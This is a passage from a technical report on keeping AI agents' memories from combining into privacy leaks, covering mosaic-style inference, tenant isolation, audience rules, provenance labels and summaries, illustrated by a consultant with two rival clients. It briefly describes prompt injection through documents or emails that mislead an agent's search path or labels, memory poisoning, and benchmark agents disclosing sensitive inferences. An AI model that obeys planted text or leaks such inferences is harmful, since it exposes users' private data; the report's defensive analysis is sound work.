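Always rejecting one member of a combination is sometimes the right answer. The rule for anonymous posts keeps the consultant's ZIP code and date of birth apart, and a check can enforce it by always withholding the date of birth from those posts. Little is lost, because a question on a medical forum rarely needs an exact birthday. The same approach doesn't work for Alder and Birch, because the practice needs each client's figures for some of its notes.

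Lahjouji and Colaco make a similar division in their survey. They define compositional leakage as disclosure that occurs only when two or more responses are combined, and call it "the least addressed by per-step controls". In their table of defences, access control is mature and covers direct disclosure but not compositional leakage.

### Evidence that harmless pieces combine

The proof shows that an item check can let a prohibited combination through, but not how often real systems combine harmless pieces into something sensitive. Intelligence analysts call this kind of combination the mosaic effect. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies it in research agents that work with a company's private documents and search the web. Each search may look harmless, but someone who sees all of them can piece together private facts about the company. Six open models frequently leaked information this way, and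 training them only to do the task better increased the leakage.

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) spread the pieces across several agents. One agent might hold a table matching customer numbers to names, another a table of purchases, and a third a table of insurance claims. None of these tables reveals much by itself, but together they show that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and so may be watching for heart trouble.

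In the experiment, a model acting as an adversary questioned the agents in turn, and each agent decided whether to answer. The 119 scenarios included harmless inferences that the agents should allow and sensitive ones that they should prevent. Patil and colleagues gave the adversary a correct plan from the start so that poor planning would not hide a leak. They tried six defences on three models. Each cell below gives the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the adversary failed, then the percentage of harmless scenarios that succeeded.

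| What each defending agent has or does | Qwen3-32B | Gemini-2.5-pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own table | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also a list of the sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Also the questions so far | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also an estimate of what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
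| Several votes by the same agent, any of which can block | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| A history shared by all the agents, and a vote in which any agent can block | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Telling the agents which combinations were sensitive barely helped. It raised the blocking rate by at most 5.4 points, and on Gemini-2.5-pro the rate fell slightly. This is expected from the proof, because an agent that knows the rule still can't see what the others have revealed. Agents that tried to guess the questioner's aim blocked far more, but on Qwen3-32B and Gemini-2.5-pro their success on harmless scenarios also fell by 12 to 13 points. Agents that pooled their histories blocked 86% to 90% of the sensitive scenarios, and their success on harmless ones was no lower than that of agents with only their own tables.

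However, GPT-5 blocked 92% with no loss on harmless scenarios when it was given the list of sensitive combinations and the questions so far, so a capable model can sometimes tell that a question is one step towards something sensitive. Current models may do better. The pieces in this experiment were also answers that several agents gave to an adversary, whereas the consultant's pieces are memories in one agent's context and nobody is attacking.

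Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, studied a setting with no adversary. They gave one agent an ordinary task and tools such as a bank statement reader and a calendar. In their example, a user asks for an expense report for a manager. The tools return a restaurant charge, a matching lunch appointment, a contact card identifying the other diner as a recruiter at a competitor, and a web search for "non-compete validity". The agent writes in the report that the user may be looking for another job.

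Their definition of a valid case is close to that of a minimal prohibited set with several members. The conclusion must be sensitive, and some combination of tool results must support it, but no single result may. Across 1,000 such cases, six models on average completed the task 98.0% of the time and disclosed the sensitive conclusion 88.6% of the time. Disclosure rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two tool results to 93.4% when it depended on five. Instructions to reveal only what the task needed, or to respect context or privacy law, reduced disclosure somewhat, but the lowest average rate was still 69.8%.

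Qiao and colleagues point out that these rates do not estimate how often assistants leak in everyday use, because they built every case to contain a trap. They also tested tool results, not memory, although both reach the model as text in the same context. Each necessary tool result contained both information the task required and a clue to the secret, so rejecting the whole result would have spoiled the task. Even a rule about sets of items would force a choice between completing the task and protecting the secret if it can only admit or drop whole items.

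Attackers can exploit the same gap. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison* that defences that screen memories as an agent stores them let through records that seem harmless and do damage only when the agent later recalls them together.

### Testing what each memory does

Judging each memory by its effect on the output can also miss memories that the output depends on. An auditor could delete B1 from the context, have the assistant write the pricing note again, and conclude that B1 played no part if the recommendation stayed the same. But suppose the store also holds a note from a later call saying that Birch's prices will not change before April. Deleting either memory alone would leave the recommendation unchanged, because the other supplies the same fact. The auditor would clear both, although the recommendation depends on Birch's plan.

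Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Influence*, prove that this can happen with any number of memories from two upwards. Let R be a set of k memories, each of which is enough to produce a certain decision, and let F(C) be 1 if context C leads to that decision:

F(C) = 1 if C contains at least one member of R, and 0 otherwise

Removing any one member leaves k − 1 others, so F stays at 1 and each memory appears to have no effect, even though removing all of them changes the decision. Conversely, if a payment needs two approvals, neither record has any effect alone, so a test that adds memories one at a time to an empty context would make both look useless.

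One test of how much this matters used 6,912 artificial decisions built from nine such patterns, in settings like calendars and access control, where a program could compute the right answer exactly. Keeping only the memories whose individual removal changed the decision preserved enough evidence in 66.7% of cases. Removing memories in groups, and splitting a group whenever its removal changed the decision, preserved enough in 100%.

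Removing memories one at a time also reached 100%, provided that each test started from the memories left after the earlier removals. This took 30 tests on average, against about 11 for group removal. Judging items in sequence works if each judgment takes the earlier ones into account, as Brewer and Nash's rule does. The failures come from judging every memory against the same fixed background. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary were studying how to shrink an agent's memory, not how to keep secrets, and they note that they cannot estimate from their benchmark how common such patterns are in natural agent histories.

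### Ordinary memory without an attacker

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest direct measurement for ordinary memory. In its example, a user asks an agent to note the date of an appointment. In another session the user mentions the program code used to book it, and in a later one comes across a directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling program at a named clinic. When the user then asks for a packing list for the next appointment, the agent may mention the counselling, although the list doesn't require it.

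Their benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases of this kind. Three validating models had to agree that no single session revealed the sensitive fact, and at least two had to recover it from the full history. Six memory systems, including Mem0, then processed each history in order, selected what to store, and recalled at most five items for a later task. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the answers and was instructed not to volunteer private facts the task didn't need. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

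Disclosure occurred in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, compared with 22.9% when the full history was in the context and zero when there was no history. The lower rates do not show that the memory systems protected anyone. LangMem had the lowest rate, but the model received all three of the service, place and date in only 60.2% of its trials. A memory system could also lead to disclosure where the full history did not. This happened in 15 of the 40 cases in which a system called A-Mem led to disclosure.

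In one experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the names and identifiers that connected different records with labels that differed from statement to statement. In the 207 cases where the service, place and date were still visible afterwards, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem, and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another system, MemGPT. A check that searched each record for those three facts would have found all three both before and after the change. Much of the risk came from the links between records, which such a check doesn't examine.

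They also tried recalling a single memory for each task. This eliminated disclosure for both systems, but task completion fell from 20.1% to 13.2% with A-Mem and from 18.1% to 16.0% with MemGPT. Limiting each context to one memory is a very blunt constraint on the whole set of memories. Yang and colleagues conclude that future systems should control "which records are brought together" as well as which ones they store or retrieve.

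This is weak evidence of how often ordinary memory systems break a rule like the consultant's. The cases are synthetic, language models judged the answers, and the small model that wrote the answers completed few of the tasks even with memories. Tests of seven open models with 3 to 31 billion parameters found disclosure with every memory system, at rates from 0.7% to 20.1%, but Yang and colleagues have not yet studied real users. The secrets in MemJoin are also facts that a reader could infer, whereas {Alder, Birch} is a written rule. None of the experiments described here, including MemJoin, gives a memory system such a rule and counts the contexts that break it.

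## Separating the memories of different users, projects and tenants

Most memories in a large system never need to appear in the same context. Suppose the service that runs the consultant's assistant also hosts a rival consultancy. No request from either practice requires the other's memories, so the service can keep them permanently separate without making any answer worse. Separation also reduces the problem that remains after checking each memory individually, because domains that can never share a context need no rule about combining them. The service can draw the boundary in several places.

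| Method | What keeps the memories apart | How it can fail | Cost in useful recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | Each search opens one store | The software opens the wrong store | Misses memories that belong on both sides, unless each store has a copy |
| Namespaces in a shared store | Each search carries a path, and the store returns only what lies under it | A search carries the wrong path, or none | Small if the paths follow the real boundaries |
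| Row-level security | The database adds the restriction to every query | The application gives the database the wrong tenant | The same as for namespaces |
| Filtering after search | Code discards forbidden results | Some route to the memories bypasses the code | Forbidden memories crowd out permitted ones |

### From separate stores to filtered results

If each domain has its own store, a search of one store cannot return memories from another. The consultant could have one store for Alder, one for Birch and one for the practice, and the assistant would open the practice's store together with one client's. Without a store for the practice, both client stores would need a copy of P1, and someone would have to update both copies whenever the format of pricing notes changed.

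Namespaces label memories, but different tenants' memories can still sit in the same index. In AWS's AgentCore, for example, namespaces are folder-like paths, and the path included with each search determines whose memories it returns. A single search without a path can return another tenant's memories. Letting the language model supply the path when it calls a search tool is even worse, because a model that is confused or follows instructions hidden in a document can supply someone else's path. The path should come from the user's login.

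Row-level security moves the restriction into the database. An administrator writes a rule once, for example that a session may see a row only if the row's tenant matches the session's. The database then applies the rule to every query, including queries whose author forgot to filter by tenant. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared a single database that enforces access this way with a common combination of a vector database, a relational database for facts about each document, and a cache. On 50,000 documents, the single database eliminated leakage between tenants and cut the delay of searches within one tenant by 74%.

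The improvement started from a low rate of leakage. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of systems that retrieve documents for a language model, reports a fall from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. If the percentage refers to those queries, the older arrangement leaked twice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the mechanism works than of how much harm it prevents. In *Securing the Agent* (2026), the baseline was a search with no authorisation check, and it returned another tenant's data in 98% to 100% of probes.

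According to *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), PostgreSQL and SQL Server have built-in row-level security, but MySQL does not. A team that uses MySQL can imitate it with views, which are saved queries that show only part of a table. But MySQL has no read-only mode for the variable that holds the current tenant, so the imitation cannot guarantee that the tenant stays fixed during a session. A company's earlier choice of database can therefore limit how well it isolates its agents' memories. Row-level security also leaves every tenant's rows in the same physical index, and *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) shows that a shared index can reveal hidden data indirectly. Tenants with very sensitive data are better off with separate stores.

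Filtering after search is the easiest method to add to an existing system. For example, the software might search all memories, take the best 20 results, discard the forbidden ones, and pass the first five that remain to the model. If more than 15 of the 20 are forbidden, the model receives fewer than five, even if the user has other good memories further down the list. This could happen often on a service with hundreds of tenants in the same trade, because their memories resemble one another. Restricting the search to permitted memories before ranking avoids this problem.

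### A route that skipped the check

All four methods require every route to the memories to respect the boundary. MemClaw, a live commercial memory service, failed to meet this requirement in May 2026. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of MemClaw by the group that built it. Within one tenant, MemClaw organises agents into fleets, and a memory can be visible to one agent, to a fleet or to the whole tenant.

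The experiment used four fleets of six agents. The first agent in each fleet stored two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself alone. Each of the 24 agents then tried to obtain all eight secrets, for a total of 192 probes. All six agents in a fleet were entitled to the fleet's secret, but only the first was entitled to its private one, so 28 probes were legitimate and 164 were not.

Searches that used the agent's own fleet as a filter still returned the secret in 72 of the 164 forbidden probes (44%) and missed it in 4 of the 28 legitimate ones. Fetching a memory directly by its identifier returned the secret in all 164 forbidden probes, but this was correct behavior because the experimenters used a key that covers the whole tenant by design.

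Margalit and colleagues found the real fault with a smaller probe. They gave agents their own keys and had one agent try to fetch a memory from another fleet, although its trust level should have confined it to its own. The fetch succeeded because MemClaw, which had identified the agent correctly, checked only the tenant on direct fetches and ignored the agent's identity. The operators fixed this the next day by applying the filter that the search route already had. In a repeat with more probes, all 36 forbidden fetches failed, and all 36 fetches by agents whose higher trust level lets them read across fleets succeeded. MemClaw now returns "not found" for a forbidden fetch, which doesn't reveal whether the memory exists.

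The evidence for the fault is a handful of probes and a reading of the code, and nobody can reproduce the fault now that the service has changed. The probes used planted secrets, and the study reports no loss to a customer. All the tests ran within one tenant, so they could not show whether MemClaw keeps different customers apart. The search rate of 44% also varied between tests. In another test, agents outside a fleet made 80 searches for facts that belonged to it and found none.

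Developers can easily miss an audience check because they tend to think of recall as search, but an agent may also fetch a memory by identifier, follow links in a graph or list recent entries. In Liu's system, the check sits inside the function that looks up an entry, so programmers who call it cannot forget the check. Liu also found that no check could handle a knowledge graph's summary of a person, because it may blend facts from several conversations without recording which came from where. The system therefore withholds such summaries from everyone but the owner.

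### Admitting a memory by its audience

Tenants and fleets come from a list of accounts, while Liu's audience rule takes the boundary from the conversation itself. With V for the set of people present now and Aud(m) for the audience that was present when the agent recorded memory m, the agent admits m only if

V ⊆ Aud(m)

This rule prevents a memory from reaching anyone outside its audience, because the test fails if any such person is present. Removing people from a conversation never reduces the memories available to it, because if V₁ ⊆ V₂ and V₂ ⊆ Aud(m), then V₁ ⊆ Aud(m). If the software cannot tell who is present, it treats V as everybody, and only public memories pass. An attacker cannot widen a planted memory's audience through its text, because the software takes the audience from the list of participants. The planted memory can still mislead the people who were in the conversation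 where it was planted, including the owner.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, extended the rule to a memory's whole life, including summaries, which get their own audiences. If the software cannot determine who was present, it does not store the memory. The owner can later share a memory with another audience, and the software keeps that grant separate from the original audience. Suppose Bob tells the agent privately that he is changing jobs, and the owner then allows the agent to mention it to Carol. The agent may now use the memory with Bob or with Carol, but not in a conversation with both. If the software merged the two audiences, the agent could use the memory in that conversation too, even though Bob may not know that Carol has heard.

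Liu tested the rule on 10,000 histories of conversations among several people, which a program generated from templates. Each history came with questions that the agent should be able to answer from memory, along with up to eight similar facts about other participants. Liu built the rule into two stores, one flat and one a graph, and compared them with other designs. Liu measured usefulness by Recall@5, defined here as the share of the permitted evidence for a question that appears in the first five results.

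| Design | Contexts with a forbidden memory | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search with no restriction | 82,266 of 100,000 | 0.674 |
| A separate store for each session | None | 0.740 |
| Filtering the first 20 results | None | 0.972 |
| Audience rule applied before ranking, in two stores | None of 200,000 | 0.972 |

The zeros were expected, because the rule excludes forbidden memories by construction, and they show only that the code applied it. The recall figures are more useful to a designer. The audience rule beat unrestricted search by 0.30, so on this test protecting privacy improved useful recall, because memories about other people no longer competed for places in the results. On one type of question, unrestricted search had a Recall@5 of 0.974 when there were no similar facts about other people and 0.616 when there were eight, while the audience rule stayed at 0.974. Separate stores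 for each session were as safe but lost much of the benefit, because they also hid facts that the same people had heard in another conversation.

Filtering after search worked as well as filtering first, but only because eight similar facts could never fill a window of 20. It was also safe in the limited sense that Liu's filter ran before anything reached the answering model. Many systems first pass the unfiltered results to a second model that reorders them, so that model processes the forbidden text. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites a study by Namboothiri in which systems that searched first and checked permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of base queries. Namboothiri argues that the check has to come before any learned component, which seems right wherever a second model handles the results.

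Under unrestricted search, forbidden memories were present in 82% of the contexts, but the answering model, GPT-5.6 Luna, used the wrong person's fact in only 7 of 9,984 answers. It never did so under the audience rule. A test that checked only the answers for such mix-ups would have found a problem in fewer than one case in a thousand. The difference of seven was also too small for Liu's planned statistical test to confirm an improvement.

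The recall result may not carry over to every system. Liu ranked memories by keywords, without embeddings, and considered every candidate. Large vector databases save time by searching only some of the entries, and Liu cites research showing that filters undermine the assumptions behind these shortcuts. Keyword ranking lets other people's memories slightly affect the order of one's own, because it weighs a word by how rare it is in the whole store. The rule also depends on identifying the people present correctly. If the software mistakes one Alice's email address for another's, the rule will admit the wrong memories without reporting an error.

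### Shared memory between colleagues

Liu's labels were exact because a program had generated the conversations. In an organisation, who may know what depends on roles and circumstances, and a language model often has to decide. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026), a benchmark of 265 scenarios, covers teams whose members share one agent system. In one scenario, the system has to decide whether a patient can leave hospital, using facts from a doctor, a physiotherapist and a social worker. Each fact has a label listing the team members who may know it.

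In the main comparison, each user had an agent that started with only that user's information, and the agents asked one another for the rest. The experimenters used GPT-5.6 Sol and counted a visibility violation whenever a fact reached a message or a store that the wrong user's agent could read. Without memory, the violation rate was between 14.9% and 28.0%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. With a private store for each agent and one shared store for all, it was between 35.6% and 50.0%. The agents also gathered a larger share of the facts they needed with these stores, by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points.

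At the same time, the share of inappropriate facts in the agents' messages to one another fell, from 9.9% to 6.4% under the strictest instructions. Gupta and colleagues explain that the agents wrote to each other less because they could read the shared store instead, so the violations had mostly moved there. Someone auditing only the messages would have seen an improvement.

These percentages are better for comparing designs than for predicting exposure rates in an office. Each scenario ran three times, and a fact counted as exposed if any run exposed it. When human annotators checked the labels of who may know what, they agreed in 80.6% of cases.

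The same benchmark shows that separating users' information can lead to worse decisions. When Claude Fable 5.1 ran as a single agent with everybody's information and no memory store, it gathered 98.7% of the necessary facts and reached the right decision in 83.3% of runs. With one agent per user, it gathered 67.5% of the facts and was right in 71.1% of runs. The single agent isn't a usable alternative, because it exposed every fact to every user by design. But an organisation that divides its data by person should expect to miss some answers that depend on several people's knowledge.

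*GATEMEM* (2026) examines the same trade-off in the assistant's answers. It has 91 long, invented histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with 2,218 questions asked at various points in them. Some questions come from people entitled to an answer, some from people who are not, and some concern facts that a user has asked the assistant to forget. Permissions change during ordinary conversation. The table gives results for GPT-5.4 under three designs. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of legitimate questions that got a full answer, and the second is the percentage of forbidden questions on which the assistant revealed something or failed to refuse or redact.

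| Setting | Whole history in the context | Plain search | Search with the asker's identity and access rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 91.4 / 10.4 | 64.8 / 25.0 | 37.1 / 10.9 |
| Office | 89.6 / 33.9 | 74.0 / 29.8 | 76.0 / 19.9 |
| Education | 85.6 / 12.8 | 32.8 / 12.8 | 22.2 / 9.4 |
| Household | 73.4 / 16.8 | 51.1 / 19.0 | 39.1 / 14.7 |

Adding access rules to search reduced violations in all four settings, but it also reduced legitimate answers in every setting except the office, by more than two fifths in the medical setting. Putting the whole history in the context looks best overall partly because *GATEMEM* scores what the assistant discloses rather than what its context contains. Under this report's definition of exposure, a context with the whole history is exposed every time someone without full access asks a question.

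Liu's filter did not make answers less useful and this one made them much less useful, probably because Liu's labels were exact and these were doubtful. Filtering by exact labels removes only what the asker is not allowed to see, while filtering by doubtful ones also removes evidence the asker is allowed to see, or makes the model refuse to be on the safe side. Other studies in the survey by Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. A filter that used a language model to infer what each role may read scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines missed and false detections, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Defences for searches that combine text and a graph remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong. It is therefore better to take labels from facts the software already has, such as the login or the open project, where possible.

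Shared memory can also do harm when nothing in it is secret. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition. Another user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets a wrong number with no warning. The consultant could have the same problem. If Alder calculates its margin without delivery costs and the assistant saves that as the way to calculate margins, Birch's next pricing note will be wrong.

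The researchers wrote 34 conventions of this kind by hand, used GPT-4o as the agent, and paired each convention with up to three later tasks from other users. With no protection on the shared memory, the convention changed the outcome in 59.6% and 70.7% of runs on two medical databases and in 57.4% on a simulated Slack workspace. The researchers chose conventions that would cause errors if the agent reused them, and tasks on which the agent succeeded without them. The figures therefore show how readily one older model misapplied a stored convention under these conditions. Blog posts have wrongly presented the range of 57% to 71% as the share of products that leak between users.

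Yang and colleagues also tried having a language model rewrite each interaction without the user's private conventions before it was stored. On Slack, where the memories were conversations, contamination fell from 57% to 6%. It fell less on the medical databases, from 71% to 33% on one and from 60% to 41% on the other, because those memories included program code. The rewriting removed the sentence that explained the convention but left the code that applied it.

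Keeping every user's memory private would prevent this, but *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) found that it gives up most of the benefit of learning from experience. In the paper's benchmark, CrossLearnBench, simulated users worked with seven combinations of model and agent software on tasks such as programming and spreadsheets. Its memory system, MIXUA, files each lesson under one of four scopes: one user with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everybody. Over the second and third rounds, the best version of MIXUA raised the share of tasks completed by 16.3 percentage points compared with no memory. Memory private to each pair of user and agent raised it by 4.3 points. A single store for everybody raised it by 11.5 points but kept hardly any of the users' personal preferences.

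MIXUA splits the record of each task into a reusable part and a protected part and gives them to two isolated writers. Whatever the protected part's writer produces can go only into its owner's memory, so MIXUA does not rely on a model to label its own output correctly. To test privacy, the researchers planted invented personal facts, such as a half-completed loan application, in the files the agents worked with. In about 18,000 checks each, three of MIXUA's four versions put none of these facts where another user could read them, and the fourth did so in 0.02% of checks. Users' preferences leaked more often, appearing in another user's memory in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks.

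That is a far better result than PiSAs reported, though the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. MIXUA's rule sets which program may write to which store, whereas the agents in PiSAs had to judge whether each fact belonged in the private store or the shared one. Where an organisation needs shared memory, MIXUA's arrangement is the better one to copy, although a model still has to make the first split. Wang and colleagues also point out that a scope in MIXUA covers either one user or all of them, so a team's secret has no proper place.

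### One owner, two clients

Most of these methods do little to keep A1 and B1 from combining in the consultant's pricing note. The audience rule admits every memory when the owner is alone with the assistant, so both still enter the context. Row-level security by tenant and namespaces by user also admit both. Counting clients as members of an audience would keep A1 out of a memo to Birch's board, but not out of the pricing note, which only the consultant reads.

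Giving each client a separate store is stricter. If the assistant can open only the practice's store and one client's, A1 and B1 cannot both enter its context. This works well when the consultant names a client or starts from inside a client's project. If the consultant just writes "Draft next quarter's pricing note" outside any project, the software has to ask which client is meant, guess or open both stores. Guessing is risky. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites a filter for confidential company information whose recall, the share of cases it caught, fell to 74.35% when users left out the project's name. Opening both stores removes the separation, as does opening Alder's store for one step of a task and Birch's for the next if the first results stay in the context.

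A stricter design would limit each session to one client's store. The consultant could then no longer ask for a single plan of January's deadlines for both clients, even if the dates are harmless. That may be acceptable for a small practice with two rivals among its clients, but it would block a lot of ordinary work at a firm with many clients, only a few of whom compete.

One part of CrossLearnBench resembles the consultant's situation because it concerns a single person's own memories. Users asked the system to restrict a certain work context to one of their agents. Without a scope specific to the user and agent, that context appeared in the memory given to their other agents in 95% of tasks. Adding the scope reduced this to 22%, but the system still had to assign each memory to the correct scope.

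Deciding where to file a memory is also a weak point of separate stores. "Birch will undercut Alder from February" belongs to both clients, so neither client's store is right for it. Separate stores don't help enforce the limit of five customer contracts, since all 40 contracts are in Alder's store. The practice's store needs the most care, because the assistant opens it alongside either client's. If general advice drawn from Alder's price plan were saved there, it would appear beside Birch's figures when the assistant opened Birch's store, even though no search had crossed between the clients' stores.

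## Recording where each memory came from, and keeping the record through summaries

The saved sentence "February is a bad month to buy cartons" comes from Alder's price plan but names no client. The rule {Alder, Birch} checks only d(m), the set of domains recorded for each memory, so a wrong or missing label makes it fail without any visible error. The rule therefore depends on domain provenance, a trusted record of which domains a memory came from. For a derived memory, such as a summary or merged note, that record must include the domains of its sources.

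### What to record with each memory

Most of this information is available only when the agent writes the memory. The record for A1 might look like this.

| Field | Value for A1 | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Alder | The project the consultant had open |
| Source | Identifier of the November conversation | The program that ran the conversation |
| Author | The consultant | The login |
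| Audience | The consultant alone | The list of participants |
| Time | 12 November, 10:42 | The server's clock |
| Earlier memories used | None | The list of memories in the context at that moment |

None of these values comes from the text of the memory or from a language model. The text may not name its domain, as in "Client will raise carton prices by 6% in February", and its author can write anything in it. If an email from one of Birch's suppliers contains the words "general market news, free to share", a model that reads the email may label the memory as general news that can be shared.

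Liu enforces this separation in code. A trusted program creates each source identifier from a fixed record of the input. The language model may write a memory's content, but it may not create, choose or edit source, audience or permission identifiers. If its output has a missing or extra source, the software discards or quarantines it. The stored record also includes how confidently the software identified the participants and which version of the policy applied, so an administrator can find the affected memories if the identification or the policy turns out to be wrong.

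Labels also need protection after the agent has written them. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory store that signs every field of a record with its author's secret key and enters a fingerprint of the record in an append-only log. Changing a label from "Alder" to "practice" would then break the signature. The signature shows who wrote the record and that nobody has altered it, but not whether the label was correct.

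Data from the channel shows where the consultant was working, but not what the consultant was talking about. If the consultant types "Birch will undercut Alder from February" into Alder's project, the project supplies only the label Alder. A sensible remedy is for the software to search each new memory for the names of clients and their products, and to add the matching domains without ever removing any. A false match then blocks a harmless memory, which is a much less serious mistake than a leak.

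Sometimes the software can't identify who is taking part in a conversation. Liu tested four policies on seven kinds of faulty identity information, such as forged, outdated and conflicting identifiers.

| Policy until the identity is settled | Probes that exposed a forbidden memory | Probes that lost a permitted one |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the doubtful identity | 11 of 13 | 1 of 43 |
| Fall back to public memories only | 0 of 13 | 15 of 43 |
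| Hold the memory back | 0 of 13 | 27 of 43 |
| Let only the owner use it | 0 of 13 | 11 of 43 |

These counts come from a small controlled test, so they can be used to rank the policies but not to predict rates in use. Restricting a doubtful memory to the owner had the smallest drawbacks of the three safe policies. But it doesn't help the consultant, who is the owner and would read the pricing note. A memory whose domain is unknown should instead count as incompatible with every client until the consultant labels it.

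### Trusted labels and guessed ones

Many stores have no such records, and their operators may hope a model can infer the labels later. Wang and colleagues measured how much trusted labels improve retrieval, using 3,767 questions from two public benchmarks and 182,908 memories divided among 87 user profiles. Searching the whole store gave a Recall@20 of 0.432. Searching only the right profile raised it to 0.533 and cut the number of memories compared with each question from about 90,000 to 1,551. A random selection of the same size gave 0.061, so the improvement came from searching the right memories, not just from searching fewer.

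Restricting the search also removed all of the other profiles' memories, which had made up 8.4% of the results that unrestricted search needed to find 80% of the evidence. This removal was guaranteed because the labels were complete and correct, so the main finding was the size of the gain in recall.

Wang and colleagues asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, to pick out inadmissible memories from the text alone, on 72 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 23.2% of the violations and discarded 5.9% of the evidence that the questions needed. Gemini 3.6 Flash caught 4.9% and discarded 2.0%. When the researchers allowed a loss of at most 1% of the evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol could meet the limit only by keeping everything, and Gemini 3.6 Flash could not meet it at any setting they tried. The candidate memories all came from the right profile, so the models were looking for forbidden or outdated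 memories, not other people's. The result is still a reason not to leave admission to a model that sees no labels.

People also had difficulty judging whether a memory was prohibited. Two annotators reviewed 207 pairs of a memory and a question. They agreed on whose memory it was in 206 pairs, but agreed on whether it was prohibited barely more often than chance. That is a good reason to record plain facts, such as which client a conversation concerned, and apply the written policy to them, since annotators and models will often disagree about whether a memory is sensitive.

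The researchers also tested restricted search with corrupted labels. When they hid a profile's own memories from it, deleted labels or swapped them, restricted search did at least as well as searching everything with 10% of labels wrong, but worse with 20% wrong. When the errors let in other profiles' memories, restricted search stayed ahead even with 50% wrong, the highest rate they tried. At that rate, 16.7% of the content came from the wrong profile. The comparison rewards finding evidence, so it does little to penalize letting in other profiles' memories, which is the error that matters most to the consultant.

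A set-level constraint is especially sensitive to that error, since a single mislabelled memory can break it. Suppose 2% of the memories labelled Alder really belong to Birch, and the software draws five of them at random. The chance that at least one is Birch's is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

so one context in ten would mix the two clients while every label in it read "Alder".

### What software can promise when it guesses the domain

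A request may have no label either, like the consultant's "Draft next quarter's pricing note." A search box that serves several departments receives mostly unlabeled requests. In *Certified Domain-Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval*, Manoharan (2026) worked out what a system can still guarantee when it has to estimate each question's domain. The aim is to control contamination, the share of returned documents that come from a domain other than the question's.

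The main test pooled 237,786 documents from four public collections. Without any control, contamination in the first ten results was 1.4% for questions about finance and 0.6% for questions about COVID-19, but 55.9% for nutrition and 63.0% for scientific claims. The average was 28.7%, which is far from the rate for any of the four. When a method controlled only the average, contamination for scientific claims exceeded the limit in all 1,000 recalibrations.

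Manoharan's method, C3R, uses a small classifier to guess the domain of the question and drops documents that match it poorly. It measures the classifier's errors on one set of labelled questions and chooses the cut-off on another. For each true domain, this gives a guarantee that holds with a chosen level of confidence:

contamination ≤ (1 − ρ) × α / (1 − π) + ρ

Here ρ is a cautious estimate of the share of the domain's questions that the classifier sends elsewhere, π is a cautious estimate of the share of questions sent to the domain that don't belong there, and α is the limit that the cut-off achieves for the questions sent to the domain. The last term counts every result for a misdirected question as wrong.

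Because of that term, no cut-off can guarantee a limit below ρ. For scientific claims ρ was 0.23, so when Manoharan asked for a limit of 5%, C3R returned nothing. It could guarantee a limit of 40%, with a Recall@10 of 0.12. At the same limit, a version that knew each question's true domain had a Recall@10 0.28 higher, which shows how much recall was lost by guessing the domain. For finance, where ρ was 0.03, guessing lowered recall very little.

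The contracts allow no contamination, so even one Birch memory among ten results, a contamination of 10%, breaks them. Any classifier that makes mistakes has ρ above zero, so this method could never guarantee what the contracts require. Alder and Birch would also be hard for the classifier to tell apart, because they are rivals and overlap about as much as two domains can. Contamination was only 7% to 8% in a pool of four technical forums on different subjects, but far higher in the worst domains of the pools with overlapping subjects. The agent has to identify the client from the open project or by asking the consultant.

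### Summarising notes from two rival clients

Good labels on the original memories are not enough, because agents keep making new memories out of old ones. Suppose the assistant records A4, "Alder will stop free delivery in March", from a call with Alder's head of sales, and B3, "Birch will keep free delivery all year", from a call with Birch's head of sales. A monthly job then uses a language model to condense the notes, and the model writes "From March, Birch will deliver free and Alder will not."

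Liu's system has four ways of handling such a summary.

| Option | What the store holds afterwards | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| One summary per source audience | A delivery summary for each client | The people on that client's call |
| Intersection of audiences | The combined summary | The consultant |
| Explicit release | The combined summary and a permission | The consultant and the people named in the permission |
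| Suppression | Only A4 and B3 | As before |

Separate summaries suit material that can be kept apart, and the intersection is for text that can't sensibly be divided. Releasing a record requires an authenticated decision about that specific record, and the release does not extend to later summaries made from it. Suppression applies when the list of sources is incomplete, or when the system can reach a source only through someone's earlier release.

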